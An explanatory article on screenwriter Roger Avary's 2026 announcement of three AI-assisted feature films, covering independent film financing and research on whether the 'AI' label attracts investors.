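# Roger Avary's AI film company and its three feature films

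## What Roger Avary announced in February 2026

In February 2026 Roger Avary, a Canadian-American screenwriter and director who shared an Academy Award for *Pulp Fiction*, announced that he had three feature films in production, all made with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). His company, General Cinema Dynamics, is making them with Massive Studios, a production company that works mainly with AI tools. Avary told the podcast host Joe Rogan that he had found it nearly impossible to get conventional films made, but that investors appeared after he founded a technology company and put the word "AI" in front of his projects.

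### Avary's career before the company

Avary was born in Manitoba in 1965 and moved with his family to Arizona and then California. As a young man he worked at Video Archives, a video rental shop in the Los Angeles area, where Quentin Tarantino was also a clerk. The two came up with the story for *Pulp Fiction* (1994), which Tarantino directed, and in 1995 they shared the Oscar for Best Original Screenplay. According to Tarantino, the part about the boxer Butch Coolidge and his gold watch came from a script Avary wrote on his own.

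By then Avary had directed a feature, *Killing Zoe* (1993), about a bank robbery in Paris. His best-known film as a director is *The Rules of Attraction* (2002), adapted from Bret Easton Ellis's novel. It was the first studio film edited in Final Cut Pro, Apple's editing software. Avary later appeared in Apple's advertisements for the program, so he had promoted a new filmmaking tool before AI.

He also wrote for other directors, adapting the video game *Silent Hill* for a 2006 film and writing *Beowulf* (2007) with the novelist Neil Gaiman. Avary had wanted to direct *Beowulf* himself, with live actors in Iceland, for about $10 million. Robert Zemeckis directed it instead, with Avary as an executive producer, and used motion capture, which records actors' movements and transfers them to computer-generated figures.

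In 2009 Avary pleaded guilty to gross vehicular manslaughter over a car crash in Ojai, California, that had killed his passenger, and a court sentenced him to a year of work furlough and five years of probation. The next feature he directed, *Lucky Day*, came out in 2019, seventeen years after *The Rules of Attraction*. Since 2022 he and Tarantino have hosted *The Video Archives Podcast*, about films from the old shop's stock of tapes. JoBlo's *Roger Avary Is the Latest to Go All-In on AI* describes the announcement as surprising because the two hosts regularly praise VHS, LaserDisc and film prints over newer formats.

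Avary never directed most of the films he planned to. He spent years on a Salvador Dalí biopic, with Al Pacino attached at one stage to play the painter. He meant to film two more of Ellis's novels, *Glamorama* and *Lunar Park*. A script he wrote for the *Phantasm* horror series had funding in 1997, but the deal collapsed when the company providing the money changed hands. His complaint about finance therefore has a long history, though money was not always the obstacle. He lost *The Sandman*, an adaptation of Gaiman's comic, because he and an executive producer disagreed about what the film should be.

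### The interview and the post

Avary made his remarks during a return appearance on *The Joe Rogan Experience*, in episode 2452, which JRE Library's *#2452* (2026) dates to 11 February 2026. The conversation ran for more than three hours, and very little of it was about AI. According to the time codes in Spoken Goods' *#2452* (2026), an automatic summary of the episode, the subject came up at three hours and two minutes, after a discussion of *The Chosen*, a crowdfunded drama about Jesus. Less than three minutes later, Rogan and Avary were discussing NASA's video feed from the space station.

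Parkel's report for The Independent, *Pulp Fiction co-writer says it was ‘impossible’ to sell his movies*, contains the longest continuous quotation from those minutes. Avary began by saying that he goes out and tries to get things made and finds it "almost impossible", though the headline omits "almost". He then said that over the last year he had built a technology company that was "basically making AI movies", and at once "money gets thrown at it". He gave two reasons: he had attached the word "AI", and the business was "a technology-based company".

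An investor may like the AI label, or may like owning part of a technology company rather than a stake in one film. These reasons are easy to confuse, and what Avary told Rogan is compatible with either. Headlines mostly focused on the label, such as The A.V. Club's *Pulp Fiction's Roger Avary said "AI" and got funding for three movies*. Avary himself encouraged this reading when he summed up his advice as "just put AI in front of it".

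Avary was less specific about the conventional route. Rude Vulture's *Roger Avery Claims AI Tech Instantly Unlocked Funding For Three New Movies* describes it as travelling to Europe and meeting companies such as A24, an American producer and distributor of independent films. That report is thin and loosely worded, and it misspells his name. Neither Rude Vulture nor Parkel lists the projects he had recently tried to sell or the people who turned them down.

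Avary then addressed the hostility to AI. "All it is, is visual effects," he said, adding that he had experience with them. Much of the dispute over his films is about whether he was right to equate AI with visual effects.

Visual effects (VFX) are images made or altered after filming or separately from it. Traditionally, artists make them with computer graphics. To put a dragon in a scene, they build a three-dimensional model, give it a skin, animate it, light it to match the set, have a computer draw it frame by frame, and lay the result over the footage. An artist can go back to any of these stages and change one thing, such as the angle of a wing.

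Generative video is moving imagery that an AI model produces from text, pictures or other footage. The user describes a shot in words, often adding a picture to set the look of a face or a room, and the model generates a finished clip, typically a few seconds long. Because the model has learned from a great deal of existing video what shots tend to look like, it can produce a dragon, for example, that nobody has built or lit. If the dragon's wing is wrong, the user usually changes the instructions or generates the clip again, and filmmakers working this way throw away much of what they generate. The same method can add a dragon behind a filmed actor or generate both the dragon and the actor.

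Soap Central's *Pulp Fiction co-writer Roger Avary embraces AI filmmaking with three films* includes a slightly fuller version of the remark, in which Avary names *Beowulf* as the source of his experience. The film makes sense as an example because almost everything on screen was computer-generated. But Avary worked on it as a writer and executive producer, while Zemeckis and the effects crew made the decisions about its images.

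Avary gave one figure, saying that what used to cost a million dollars a minute now costs $5,000. He did not make clear whether he meant a minute of effects or of finished film. He called this an exciting time for independent cinema.

He also made the announcement in a post on X, which Soap Central reproduces. He wrote that General Cinema Dynamics was "working closely" with Massive Studios to bring "feature-length AI productions to theatres", and that three features were "in active production". The post is a better source than the podcast for information about the partnership, but a worse one for information about the money.

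The trade paper Variety reported the Rogan remarks, and The A.V. Club took its quotations from Variety. Ruimy's *Roger Avary Says He Couldn't Get a Movie Made* (2026) was on his site, World of Reel, by 15 February. All of this coverage draws on one short stretch of conversation and a two-sentence post, so the claim that investors came forward rests on Avary's own account of his business, however many articles repeat it.

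The timing helped the story spread. Ruimy noted that a clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, generated from a short written prompt with the new video model Seedance 2.0, had gone viral that same week. No Film School's *‘Pulp Fiction’ Co-Writer Roger Avary Announces He’s Using AI* attributed the renewed argument over AI filmmaking to Seedance and another recent model, Kling 3.0. Other directors were already involved in that argument. Darren Aronofsky had drawn anger with *On This Day… 1776*, a web series about the American Revolution that uses generated performers with human voices. Doug Liman was preparing *Killing Satoshi*, a film about Bitcoin with a well-known cast and, according to JoBlo, extensive use of AI. Ruimy thought most of the vocal part of the industry was firmly against the technology, but he named several eminent people who had spoken up for it, including the cinematographer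 Roger Deakins and the directors Werner Herzog and Paul Schrader.

### The three films

Avary described the films to Rogan only by genre. One is a family Christmas film that he said would be in theatres "this holiday season", meaning the end of 2026. Another is a faith-based film, aimed at religious, mostly Christian, audiences, which he promised for "next Easter". Easter 2026 was less than eight weeks away when he spoke, and both Soap Central and The A.V. Club took him to mean 2027. The third is "a big romantic war epic", for which he gave no date.

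Two of the three films are tied to a time of year. A Christmas film that misses December has to wait a year or come out when few people want it, so Avary had committed himself to finishing a feature and getting it into theatres within about ten months. Cheap images would matter most for the war film, because battles and crowds are expensive to stage or to create with conventional computer graphics.

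Avary's phrase "in active production" could mean anything from a full crew at work to a first batch of test scenes. On a conventional film, production is the shoot, which has a start date, a crew and a location, and outsiders tend to hear about it. A film that relies on generated images may have no distinct shoot, since a few people at desks can generate, edit and replace shots for months.

It was also unclear how much of each film a model would generate. Parkel calls the films "AI-driven" and Avary calls them "AI productions", but both terms are vague. According to JoBlo, however, Massive Studios said on X that the films would blend traditional filmmaking with AI. That could mean filmed actors in generated settings, or people writing, directing and editing while a model generates every picture. JoBlo asked whether the films would have actors, and whether AI would handle the visuals, whole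 sequences or even the script, and found no answer. The A.V. Club judged the footage on Massive's website to be plainly AI-generated. That indicates the studio's usual style, but the website did not identify the footage as coming from Avary's films.

### General Cinema Dynamics and Massive Studios

Avary founded General Cinema Dynamics in 2025 and calls it a technology company. Ruimy calls it a "production banner", the industry term for the name under which a producer makes films. That description fits at least as well, based on what was public in February 2026, because the only products Avary had announced were films. The main support for his own term is Rude Vulture's report that he described a "proprietary stack of technology", meaning software tools the company owns, but the report doesn't explain what the tools do. It also places him in Texas and says he formed the company in partnership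 with Massive. Avary's post, which deserves more trust on the partnership, instead describes two businesses working together.

*Creating the Impossible with AI* (2025), a promotional interview published by the video software maker Topaz Labs, names the co-founders of Massive Studios, which some reports call Massive AI Studios, as Reza Sixo Safai, Alex Patrascu and Mike Ewing. It describes Massive as one of Hollywood's first "fully AI-native" production companies, meaning that the founders built the business around AI tools instead of adding them to an existing studio. Safai said in the interview that AI let the team do in days what used to take months, though he insisted that the aim was storytelling, not speed. According to Topaz, the studio had by then generated millions of prompts, the written instructions that a user gives to a model.

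Massive also has a partnership with Genvid, a New York media-technology company that previously made interactive series, including one set in the world of *Silent Hill*, the game Avary had adapted for film. Genvid announced in a press release, *Emmy Award-Winning, Pixar Veteran Commercially Releases “The Seeker,” An AI Generated Film*, that Massive would use a customised version of Genvid's software for making long AI videos.

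The software gives some idea of how a studio like Massive works. A team starts from a script and generates reference pictures of the locations and props, so that a room looks the same each time it appears. It then divides each scene into shots and sets keyframes, still images that fix how a shot should look at a given point. Video models from other companies, including Google, Runway and Kling, turn these into moving clips, and the team adds dialogue and edits the result on a timeline. Supervisors approve the work and track spending on one screen. If General Cinema Dynamics also relies on outside video models, the "proprietary" part of its technology is probably the workflow around them. This is a guess, as Genvid's announcement mentions neither Avary nor his company, and his films may use other software.

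In the same release, Genvid's chief executive, Jacob Navok, compared Patrascu to John Lasseter, who directed *Toy Story* at Pixar, though Navok was a supplier praising a customer. Massive says it works in film, television, animation and branded content (videos that companies pay for to promote themselves), but neither Genvid nor Topaz Labs names a feature film that Massive had completed. Holding a story together for ninety minutes, with the same faces and places throughout, is harder than making a striking short clip, and on this evidence Massive had yet to show that it could do it.

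### What Avary left out

Parkel, Ruimy, JoBlo, No Film School and The A.V. Club do not name any investors or say how much they invested. They also do not report the films' budgets, casts, titles or directors. "Money gets thrown at it" could describe a few hundred thousand dollars from friends or a large investment round from professional funds, and the coverage does not show which.

Avary named no distributor in February. A distributor books a film into theatres and usually pays to advertise it. Producers can also hire theatres themselves or make a deal late, so the Christmas film could still appear, but until somebody agreed to show it, the release date was only Avary's intention. No Film School questioned whether announcements like this lead to films or only to headlines.

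What Avary said and wrote that week comes down to five claims:

1. Conventional film finance was all but closed to him.
2. Investors came forward because he attached the word "AI" to his projects and ran them through a technology company.
3. AI, as filmmakers use it, is nothing more than visual effects.
4. Work that used to cost a million dollars a minute now costs $5,000 a minute, at high quality.
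5. The films will play in theatres, beginning with the Christmas film at the end of 2026.

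## Financing a single film and financing a film company

The producers of an independent feature raise the budget themselves instead of getting it from a studio, and they rarely find one backer for all of it. The average independent feature in 2024 combined 4.1 sources of money, according to a trade association's figure in Vitrina's *Film Financing*. Producers have to get several parties to commit when each would rather commit after the others, which partly explains why Avary called this kind of financing "almost impossible".

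### How producers put a budget together

The producer starts with a script and tries to attach a director and actors, meaning they agree to make the film if it gets financed. The script, people and budget form a "package". The cast usually matters most. Maya Amsellem, a sales executive at the Berlin film market, which opened the day after Avary's interview, told Screen Daily (2026) that distributors want certainty that a film is happening and that "the cast helps them put a value on it".

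A sales agent then offers the package to distributors abroad, who may buy the rights before the film is finished. In such a pre-sale, a German company might promise $300,000 for the right to release the film in Germany. The distributor typically pays most of that on delivery, which is too late to pay a crew, so the producer takes the signed contract to a bank. Phadnis and Barai (2026) explain in a guide for producers that a specialist bank lends against the contract, at a discount for risk, and is repaid first.

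Governments offer tax credits to get productions to spend money locally. Vitrina puts the credits at 25% to 40% of qualifying spending, and qualifying spending is usually less than the whole budget. Some governments pay a cash rebate. Others give the producer a credit against tax, which the producer has to sell or transfer to turn into cash, according to the CalArts film school handout *Sources of Financing* (2019).

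A gap loan covers part of the money a film still lacks. It is secured by the rights to territories that no distributor has bought yet, so the lender relies on a sales agent's estimate of what those rights will sell for. According to the website Daily Ovation, the estimate must be at least 1.2 to 1.5 times the loan. Gap lenders also want all the other financing in place first. They turn down producers whose tax credit has not been approved, whose investors have promised money but not sent it, or whose pre-sales are "expected" but not under contract, according to Daily Ovation's *What gap financiers actually evaluate, and why most producers misunderstand the instrument* (2026).

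Private investors supply the equity. The producer often sets up a company for the one film and sells them shares in it, as Media Services' *The Definitive Guide to Financing Your Film* describes. These investors have no collateral and are paid only after the lenders.

Lenders usually also want a completion bond, which guarantees that the film will be finished and delivered to its distributors. The producer buys the bond from a specialist company. If the production runs out of money, that company pays to complete the film or repays the financiers. Vitrina's *Film Financing Explained* advises producers to have the bond in place, or at least under way, before they approach a lender.

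If one party drops out, the others may have grounds to leave too. Losing a single backer can end a film, as happened with Avary's *Phantasm* project.

### Who gets paid first

Suppose a hypothetical film costs $5 million. Investors put in $2 million of equity, tax credits provide $1.25 million, foreign pre-sales provide $1 million, and a gap loan covers the last $750,000. The equity, tax credits and debt are within the ranges in Daily Ovation's *The New Rules of Indie Film Financing* (2026), which are 30–60% for equity, 20–40% for tax credits and 10–25% for debt.

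The production has already spent the money from the pre-sales and tax credits. Everyone else depends on what distributors in the remaining territories, including the United States, pay over after they and the cinemas have taken their shares. That is far less than the box office.

The film industry calls the order of repayment the waterfall. In an example from Daily Ovation, the gap lender is paid first and receives $900,000 to cover the loan and interest. The sales agent then takes a fifth of the income for commission and expenses. Next, the investors collect until they have 120% of their stake, or $2.4 million. After that, $300,000 goes to deferred fees, which is pay that the filmmakers agreed to wait for. The investors and the producer split the rest equally. Real contracts vary, and a sales agent may well be paid before the lender.

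| Illustration, in $ millions | Film earns 3 | Film earns 6 | Film earns 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap lender | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Sales agent | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Investors, up to 120% of their stake | 1.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Deferred fees | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Investors' half of the profit | 0 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| Producer's half of the profit | 0 | 0.6 | 3.0 |
| **Investors' total, on a stake of 2.0** | **1.5** | **3.0** | **5.4** |

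Somebody who invested $100,000 would get back $75,000, $150,000 or $270,000. The investors break even when the film earns about $3.6 million. If the money takes three years to come back, the middle result is a return of between 14% and 15% a year. Phadnis and Barai write that individuals who invest in independent films often look for 15% to 25%. The producer does worse. In Daily Ovation's own example, a film that brings in $2.5 million leaves the producer with a profit share of $45,000.

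Because a place in this repayment order is valuable, people argue over how to classify their money. Screen Australia (2020), a government funding agency, warned applicants not to label a gap loan as equity merely because the lender wanted a place in the repayment schedule. The film trade calls such money "gappity".

Pre-sales protect the equity investors. If the $1 million of pre-sales fell through and investors had to replace it, they would have $3 million at risk, and the film would need to earn about $4.9 million before they broke even. The unsold territories might still bring in money later, but the investors would bear the risk that they did not.

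### The market in 2025 and 2026

Avary said that he had built his company over the previous year, so the refusals he complained of probably date from 2025 or earlier. That was a bad time to sell a package. FilmTake's *AFM 2025* (2025) described fewer buyers and smaller advances at the American Film Market, the main autumn sales event in Los Angeles. Even well-reviewed films struggled to sell in more than a dozen worthwhile territories. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), a Council of Europe body, put film production in the US and Canada in 2025 at 72% of its average for 2017 to 2019. World production was back to 100% and Europe was at 115%, so the slump was in North America.

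Weak demand at home made foreign pre-sales more important. The Ankler's *Indies' New Foreign-Presale Rules* (2025) called them a decisive force in what gets financed, and nearly every dealmaker its reporter interviewed brought up the action star Jason Statham unprompted. Foreign distributors want to know whether a film will sell in their territory and whether their television partners will pay for it later, and casting Statham reassures them on both points. By the following May, according to FilmTake's *Cannes 2026* (2026), buyers increasingly asked for footage or a completed film and gambled less often on mid-budget prestige projects.

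Elsa Ramo, a Los Angeles lawyer who works on independent deals, told Screen Daily (2026) that it was "the softest, most unreliable US market it's been for a while". She expected producers to spend Cannes courting equity investors to make up for the uncertainty. Some producers had already stopped waiting for pre-sales. David Siegel and Scott McGehee, for example, financed Ira Sachs's *The Man I Love*, which stars Rami Malek, entirely with equity from their own company and several partners.

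Large festival sales continued throughout. The Ankler reported that the distributor Mubi paid $24 million for *Die, My Love* at Cannes in 2025. A year later A24 bought *Club Kid* for a reported $17 million, according to Screen Daily (2026), which found few other bidding wars. Focus Features paid $16 million for *Obsession*, a horror film with no recognisable stars that cost less than $1 million, after its premiere at the Toronto festival in 2025. Chitwood and Gonzalez (2026) reported in *As TIFF Launches Its First Market, Buyers Are on the Hunt* that it went on to make more than $500 million. But somebody had already risked the money to make these films before they were sold. A festival sale does nothing directly for a director who has only a script, though it may encourage the next investor.

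By September 2026 the mood had changed. After a record $4.7 billion summer at the box office, *Indie Film's Plot Twist* (Cullins, 2026) reported that distributors were "really hungry", that capital was plentiful and that there were too few films to buy. Its sources were mostly agents and financiers, who profit when people believe the market is strong. Even so, their account is hard to reconcile with a market where getting a film made is almost impossible. They said there was a shortage of films because films had become too expensive to make and because American pay television, which used to give independent films a second income, had declined sharply. In the illustration above, those changes mean a higher budget and lower earnings, so an investor with plenty of money could still turn the film down.

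The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Fiction film financing in Europe* (2026) analysed the financing plans of 673 European films released in 2023. The median budget was €2.17 million. Direct public funding supplied 26% of the money, production incentives 21%, broadcasters 18%, producers 17%, pre-sales 15% and private equity 1%. Much of this funding depends on where a film is made and by whom, so on his trips to Europe, Avary, as an American director with an American project, is mostly competing for the pre-sales.

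On this evidence, "almost impossible" is believable for a mid-budget film without a major star, particularly in 2025, but too strong for independent film as a whole. A producer who could make a film for under $1 million had better prospects, though few war epics can be made on that budget.

### How Avary's own record counts

Avary's Oscar for *Pulp Fiction* ought to get him meetings with almost anyone in the business. He has also worked in genres that sell. He wrote the horror film *Silent Hill*, and Caroline Couret-Delègue of the sales company Film Seekers told Screen Daily at the Berlin market that action and distinctive horror still sold best for her.

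A distributor prices a new film largely on its cast and on how similar films have done recently, and Avary's 1995 screenwriting award doesn't affect either. He has directed little recently besides *Lucky Day*, a low-budget crime film. One maxim among dealmakers, quoted in The Ankler's *New Rules of Indie Film Pricing* (2026), is to take a creative risk or a financial one "but never both", and his Dalí biopic would probably have been both.

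Of the three films Avary has announced, the romantic war epic would be the hardest to finance conventionally, since it needs a large budget and therefore stars. The Christmas film might have had a chance. Tamara Birkemoe, who runs the production and sales company Palisades Park Pictures, told Screen Daily in May that people wanted to forget what was going on outside, citing *The Magic Faraway Tree*, a family film that had by then grossed more than $25 million internationally.

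Buyers may also have been refusing particular scripts, budgets or casts, and not Avary himself.

### Buying a share of the company instead

An investor in a single film owns part of that film, while an investor in a company like General Cinema Dynamics owns part of all three films, any software the company develops, and the proceeds if somebody buys the business. The founder has to persuade investors once, whereas a conventional producer has to find new backers for every film.

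Investing in a film company is a different bet from investing in a single film, as the same illustrative numbers show. Suppose three films each need $2 million of equity and earn $3 million, $6 million and $12 million. An investor who put $2 million into each film separately would get back $1.5 million, $3 million and $5.4 million, or $9.9 million in all.

Now suppose the investor pays the same $6 million for half the shares in a company that makes all three films. The company collects the $13.5 million left after gap lenders, sales agents and deferred fees are paid, and spends $1.5 million on salaries and software. If it pays out the remaining $12 million, the investor gets $6 million, which only returns the original stake. The film investor did better because the contract for each film put investors ahead of the producer, while ordinary shareholders split the money with the founders from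 the first dollar.

The company's shares become attractive if somebody buys the business. The last row of the table includes a hypothetical sale price of $20 million in addition to the cash already paid out.

| Illustration: what $6 million brings back, in $ millions | Films earn 3, 6 and 12 | All three films earn 3 |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million in each film | 9.9 | 4.5 |
| Half the company, no sale | 6.0 | 1.5 |
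| Half the company, sold for $20 million | 16.0 | 11.5 |

If all three films are weak and lose money, the shareholder loses three-quarters of the investment and the film investor loses a quarter. But if a buyer values the company for something other than these films, the shareholder nearly doubles the investment, though a buyer might pay much less after three failures. Professional investors also tend to negotiate preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before the founders do.

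The company does not have to pay its shareholders when a film earns money. Under a film's repayment contract, the people named in it receive the income as it arrives. A company's directors can instead spend the income from a successful Christmas film on the next production or on engineers, and the shareholders may receive no cash until the business is sold.

These terms suit technology investors, who expect to lose money on most companies and make it back on a few. They don't have to judge whether a romantic war epic will pre-sell in Germany. They have already put large sums into AI video. Fortune (2025) reported that Runway, which sells video-generation tools, had raised more than $500 million from backers including SoftBank and Nvidia. Cullins has also profiled eight venture capital firms and fourteen private equity firms interested in Hollywood, so the two kinds of investor increasingly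 overlap.

Investors without film experience may also skip checks that the slower route requires of a producer. According to Phadnis and Barai, experienced film investors back producers who can show signed agreements, proof that they own the rights, a commitment from a completion guarantor, and a repayment forecast that includes a bad case. The guarantor checks the budget and schedule because it has to pay if they are wrong. A company that raises all its money by selling shares can start work sooner because it needs none of this, but nobody outside the company is then obliged to see that the films get finished.

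It is unknown whether Avary's investors bought shares in his company or financed the films individually. His phrase "a technology-based company" suggests they bought shares, as does JoBlo's account that he built a tech company and raised enough capital to go straight into production, but JoBlo was paraphrasing the podcast. The investors could equally have put money into each film through a separate company, or done some of both. Returns on an investment in the films would depend on how those films sell, while shareholders in General Cinema Dynamics could profit even if the films lose money, provided somebody later wants to buy the company.

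## Whether the word "AI" brings in investors

Avary told Rogan that it was "so easy" to get his AI films going and "so difficult" to get a traditional film made, in the fuller quotation that The A.V. Club printed. His explanation amounts to an argument in four steps:

1. He pitched conventional films, and investors turned them down.
2. He founded a company to make films with AI.
3. Investors then put in money.
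4. Therefore the AI label brought the money.

Avary's trouble with conventional films is believable, given how weak the market was in 2025, and nobody disputes that he founded the company. No investor has publicly confirmed backing it, though somebody must be paying for the work if three films are in production. The conclusion that the "AI" label brought in the money is weaker, because he changed several other things when he adopted the label, and any of them could have been the reason.

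### What else Avary changed

The most obvious alternative explanation is price. If his figure of $5,000 a minute covers finished film, a ninety-minute feature would cost $450,000. An investor who would never put $10 million into a romantic war epic might risk part of that $450,000, and one wealthy person could pay for the whole film.

He also offered three films at once, which spreads investors' risk. If each film independently had a one-in-three chance of making a profit, an investor in one film would have a 67% chance of backing an unprofitable film, while an investor in all three would have a 30% chance that none made a profit. The real protection is smaller because Avary's films share a team and a technology, and audiences who dislike AI may avoid all of them.

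Genre may also have affected investors' interest. A Christmas film is probably easier to sell than a Salvador Dalí biopic. Avary did not tell Rogan whether investors had turned down these three films or older, more personal ones.

If Avary sold shares in the company, he may also have reached technology investors, who had probably never seen his earlier pitches. In that case, his backers were different people from those who had turned him down, and he may only have found more receptive investors.

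Finally, Avary's partner, Massive Studios, had working tools and had already put generated footage on its website. A director with a script usually has nothing to show until somebody pays for a shoot. Film buyers were increasingly asking to see footage before they committed, and investors may have wanted to see it too.

### Separating the label from the rest

In principle, an experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could write two versions of the pitch for the Christmas film, identical except that one mentions AI. They would then recruit investors with similar wealth and experience and randomly assign each to read one version. If the investors who read about AI offered more money, the label made the difference. The other explanations could be tested the same way.

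| Explanation | Change to the pitch that should put investors off |
|---|---|
| The AI label | Remove every mention of AI and keep the rest |
| Lower budgets | Ask for a conventional budget |
| Several films at once | Offer one film instead of three |
| Saleable genres | Replace the Christmas film with the Dalí biopic |
| Company equity | Sell a share of each film instead of the company |
| A partner with working tools | Leave out Massive Studios and its footage |

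The effect of the word "AI" is harder to isolate than the table suggests, because the word also explains a low budget. Without an explanation, an investor who reads that a war epic will cost less than $1 million will suspect a mistake. The word would then attract money by making the budget credible, which is a more sensible reason to invest than excitement about a fashionable technology. To separate these reasons, the experimenter could show all the investors the same finished scenes and the same firm price, but tell only half the investors that AI had produced the scenes.

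Nobody appears to have tried this on film investors, but Avary's records could settle part of the question. If they show that an investor refused the Christmas film as a conventional project and later backed it as an AI film on the same budget and terms, that would be good evidence for his account.

### Companies that changed their names

Economists have studied a rougher version of the experiment, in which a company adopts a fashionable word and the stock market reacts. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) looked at companies that took internet-related "dotcom" names during the boom of the late 1990s. Their abnormal returns, the part of a share's gain that the general movement of the market does not explain, were about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, and the shares did not fall back afterwards. Companies with little internet business gained about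 as much as companies with a lot, which is the best evidence in this research that a label can raise a share price by itself.

But almost all of the 95 companies in the sample traded over the counter, outside the major exchanges, as the fund manager Owen Lamont notes in *Name changes as a bubble symptom*. Small stocks like these can jump on very little buying.

Lee (2001) also found in *What's in a name.com?* that dotcom names raised share prices, but by significantly more when the company made other strategic changes at the same time. Avary's case looks more like that of the companies that made other changes, since he had a partner and a new way of making films as well as the word "AI".

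Later fashions produced similar jumps in share prices that did not always last. In December 2017 a soft-drinks company, Long Island Iced Tea, renamed itself Long Blockchain after the technology behind Bitcoin, and its shares rose by almost 300%. *Blockchain hysteria* (Jain and Jain, 2019) examined companies that added "blockchain" or "bitcoin" to their names. Their shares beat the market for two months, but five months after the change the abnormal returns had turned negative.

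A company that changes its name usually changes its business plan too, so a rise in its share price might still be a reasonable response to news. As evidence against this, Lamont points out that investors also buy the wrong companies. In January 2026, shares in Greenland Technologies, a New Jersey machinery company, rose and fell in response to political news about the island of Greenland.

The record for AI names is mixed. Lamont counted 33 companies on major US exchanges that took AI-themed names between 2023 and April 2026, including 17 in 2025. As far as he knew, most of these changes brought no spectacular rise in share price.

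There were two exceptions, both in April 2026. Shares in Myseum, a social media company with annual revenue of $550, rose 129% when it announced that it would become Myseum.AI. Allbirds, a shoe company that had sold its brand and other assets for $39 million, announced that it would become NewBird AI and rent out computing power. Its shares rose 582% in a day, taking its market value from $22 million to $148 million. By the next day's close, the gain had shrunk to a little over 300%, according to Axios' *With Allbirds AI pivot, a familiar strategy takes flight* (2026). The company has since changed its name again, to Smartbird, and hired a chief executive from an AI company, as Wright reported in *Allbirds stock takes flight after announcing new CEO and name change*.

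Lamont suggests that Allbirds took off where most others had not because consumers already knew the brand. Avary may have had the same advantage over unknown directors who call their projects AI films, because he shared an Oscar for *Pulp Fiction*.

Avary's claim, however, is about raising money, and a higher share price does not in itself give a company cash. The closer parallel in the Allbirds story is the $50 million in financing that the company said it expected from an unnamed investor. Private investors like that one can also question the founder and inspect the business before they pay, which people buying a few shares online rarely do.

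### How investors respond to AI claims

Professional investors seem to look past the word "AI" at least sometimes. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, compared how much 721 US public companies talked to investors about AI between 2016 and 2024 with the share of their staff who had AI jobs. Li counted AI terms in executives' prepared remarks on earnings calls, the quarterly presentations companies give to investors, and worked out the share of staff from employees' résumés.

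When a company talked more about AI, its shares did slightly better in the three days around its results. AI hiring had no such effect. More talk also did not predict more AI hiring over the next two years, so investors were rewarding statements that were a poor guide to what the company would do next.

Funds that specialise in AI companies were more likely to hold shares in companies with more AI staff, and talking about AI without hiring for it did almost nothing to attract them. Other funds were less discerning. Over nine months to a year, the market also marked down the companies that had only talked. If Avary's backers know AI well, the label alone probably didn't persuade them, but it could have had more effect on wealthy people who were new to the field.

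On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, the AI label reduces funding. In August 2023 the site began requiring creators to disclose how their projects used AI. *How to Disclose?* (Wang and Liang, 2026) compares the change in funding for AI projects with the change for all other projects over the same period. It estimates that the rule cut the money AI projects raised by 39.8% and their number of backers by 23.9%.

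This is the closest anyone has come to the experiment described above, but Wang and Liang used keywords to identify AI projects, including those from before the rule. The early projects were therefore probably ones whose creators had chosen to mention AI, so some of the drop may reflect a change in which projects the keywords matched.

They also ran four randomised experiments online, using real disclosure statements from Kickstarter. In each, some participants read the original statement and others read a version with one feature reversed, such as how much work the AI did. Participants were less willing to pledge money when AI did more of the work, because they thought less of the creator's competence. Specific, believable statements helped, but gushing ones backfired because they made people suspect the creator of exaggerating.

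Kickstarter backers usually get a copy of the product rather than a share of the profits, so they gain nothing if AI makes it cheaper to produce, whereas Avary's investors do. Someone who dislikes AI films could still expect to make money from them, so the word "AI" could repel Kickstarter backers and still attract investors. But investors also need people to buy tickets, and ticket buyers may react more like Kickstarter backers.

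### AI's share of venture capital

Avary went looking for money during an investment boom. Venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, invested $512 billion worldwide in 2025. AI companies received more than half of that money in slightly under a third of the deals, according to SiliconANGLE's *PitchBook* (2026), an article on figures from the data company PitchBook.

The imbalance grew in 2026. AI took 86% of American venture money in the first half of the year, or $355.9 billion of $412.7 billion, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026). *Global Venture Funding Hit $698B Through Q3 as Deal Count Fell 23%* (Dominguez, 2026) puts the share at 82.7% for the year through September. Worldwide, AI took almost two-thirds of venture money in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026).

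Very little of this reached companies the size of Avary's. Rounds of $100 million or more accounted for 87.5% of the American total in the first half of 2026. The smaller rounds totaled $51.4 billion, less than the $65 billion that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised in one round. In 2025 smaller rounds took 33.1% of $319.2 billion, or about $53 billion every six months, so the amount going into them hardly changed while the total rose sharply. The boom may still have helped Avary by making people eager to own something connected with AI, but the headline percentages do not show that small AI companies raised money easily.

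Valuations give more support to his claim. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026), a review of 2025 by a company that keeps ownership records for startups, compared AI companies with others at the same stage. The median valuation was 38% higher for AI companies in Series A rounds, often a startup's first large round, and 193% higher in the latest-stage rounds. But AI companies may also grow faster or employ scarcer people, so the label does not necessarily explain the gap. Some also build their own general-purpose models, a very different business from film production. The review gives $300 million as a possible median Series A valuation for those startups, against $55 million for companies outside AI.

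Sudarmaji (2026), in *Do AI startups receive systematically higher funding than non-AI startups?*, found no statistical advantage for AI companies. Across 2,850 startups, the latest funding averaged $115 million for AI companies and $118 million for the rest. The difference remained insignificant after Sudarmaji allowed for industry, age, staff numbers and market size. However, the data look unreliable, so Carta's figures deserve more weight. Sudarmaji's data come from Kaggle, where anyone can post a dataset, and include almost as many companies that had reached a stock market listing as companies at the first stage of fundraising, although most startups never come close to a listing.

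### Other film companies that raised money on AI

In June 2026 Google invested $75 million in A24, which Rude Vulture had cited as an example of the established companies a director meets on the traditional route. *A24 Films succumbs to the AI darkside* (Bellamy, 2026) gives the terms. A24 gets access to the research and infrastructure of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, whose researchers will help the studio develop new ways of working. Google gets no access to A24's films or data.

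A24 described the deal as "a research partnership" in an email quoted in WIRED's *A24 Knows You’re Mad About the Google AI Collab*. The work belongs to A24 Labs, a technology business within the company. Google develops AI itself, so A24's use of the word "AI" is unlikely to be why it invested. A24 could offer a respected name and experienced filmmakers to help shape new tools, and it had both before it had any AI business.

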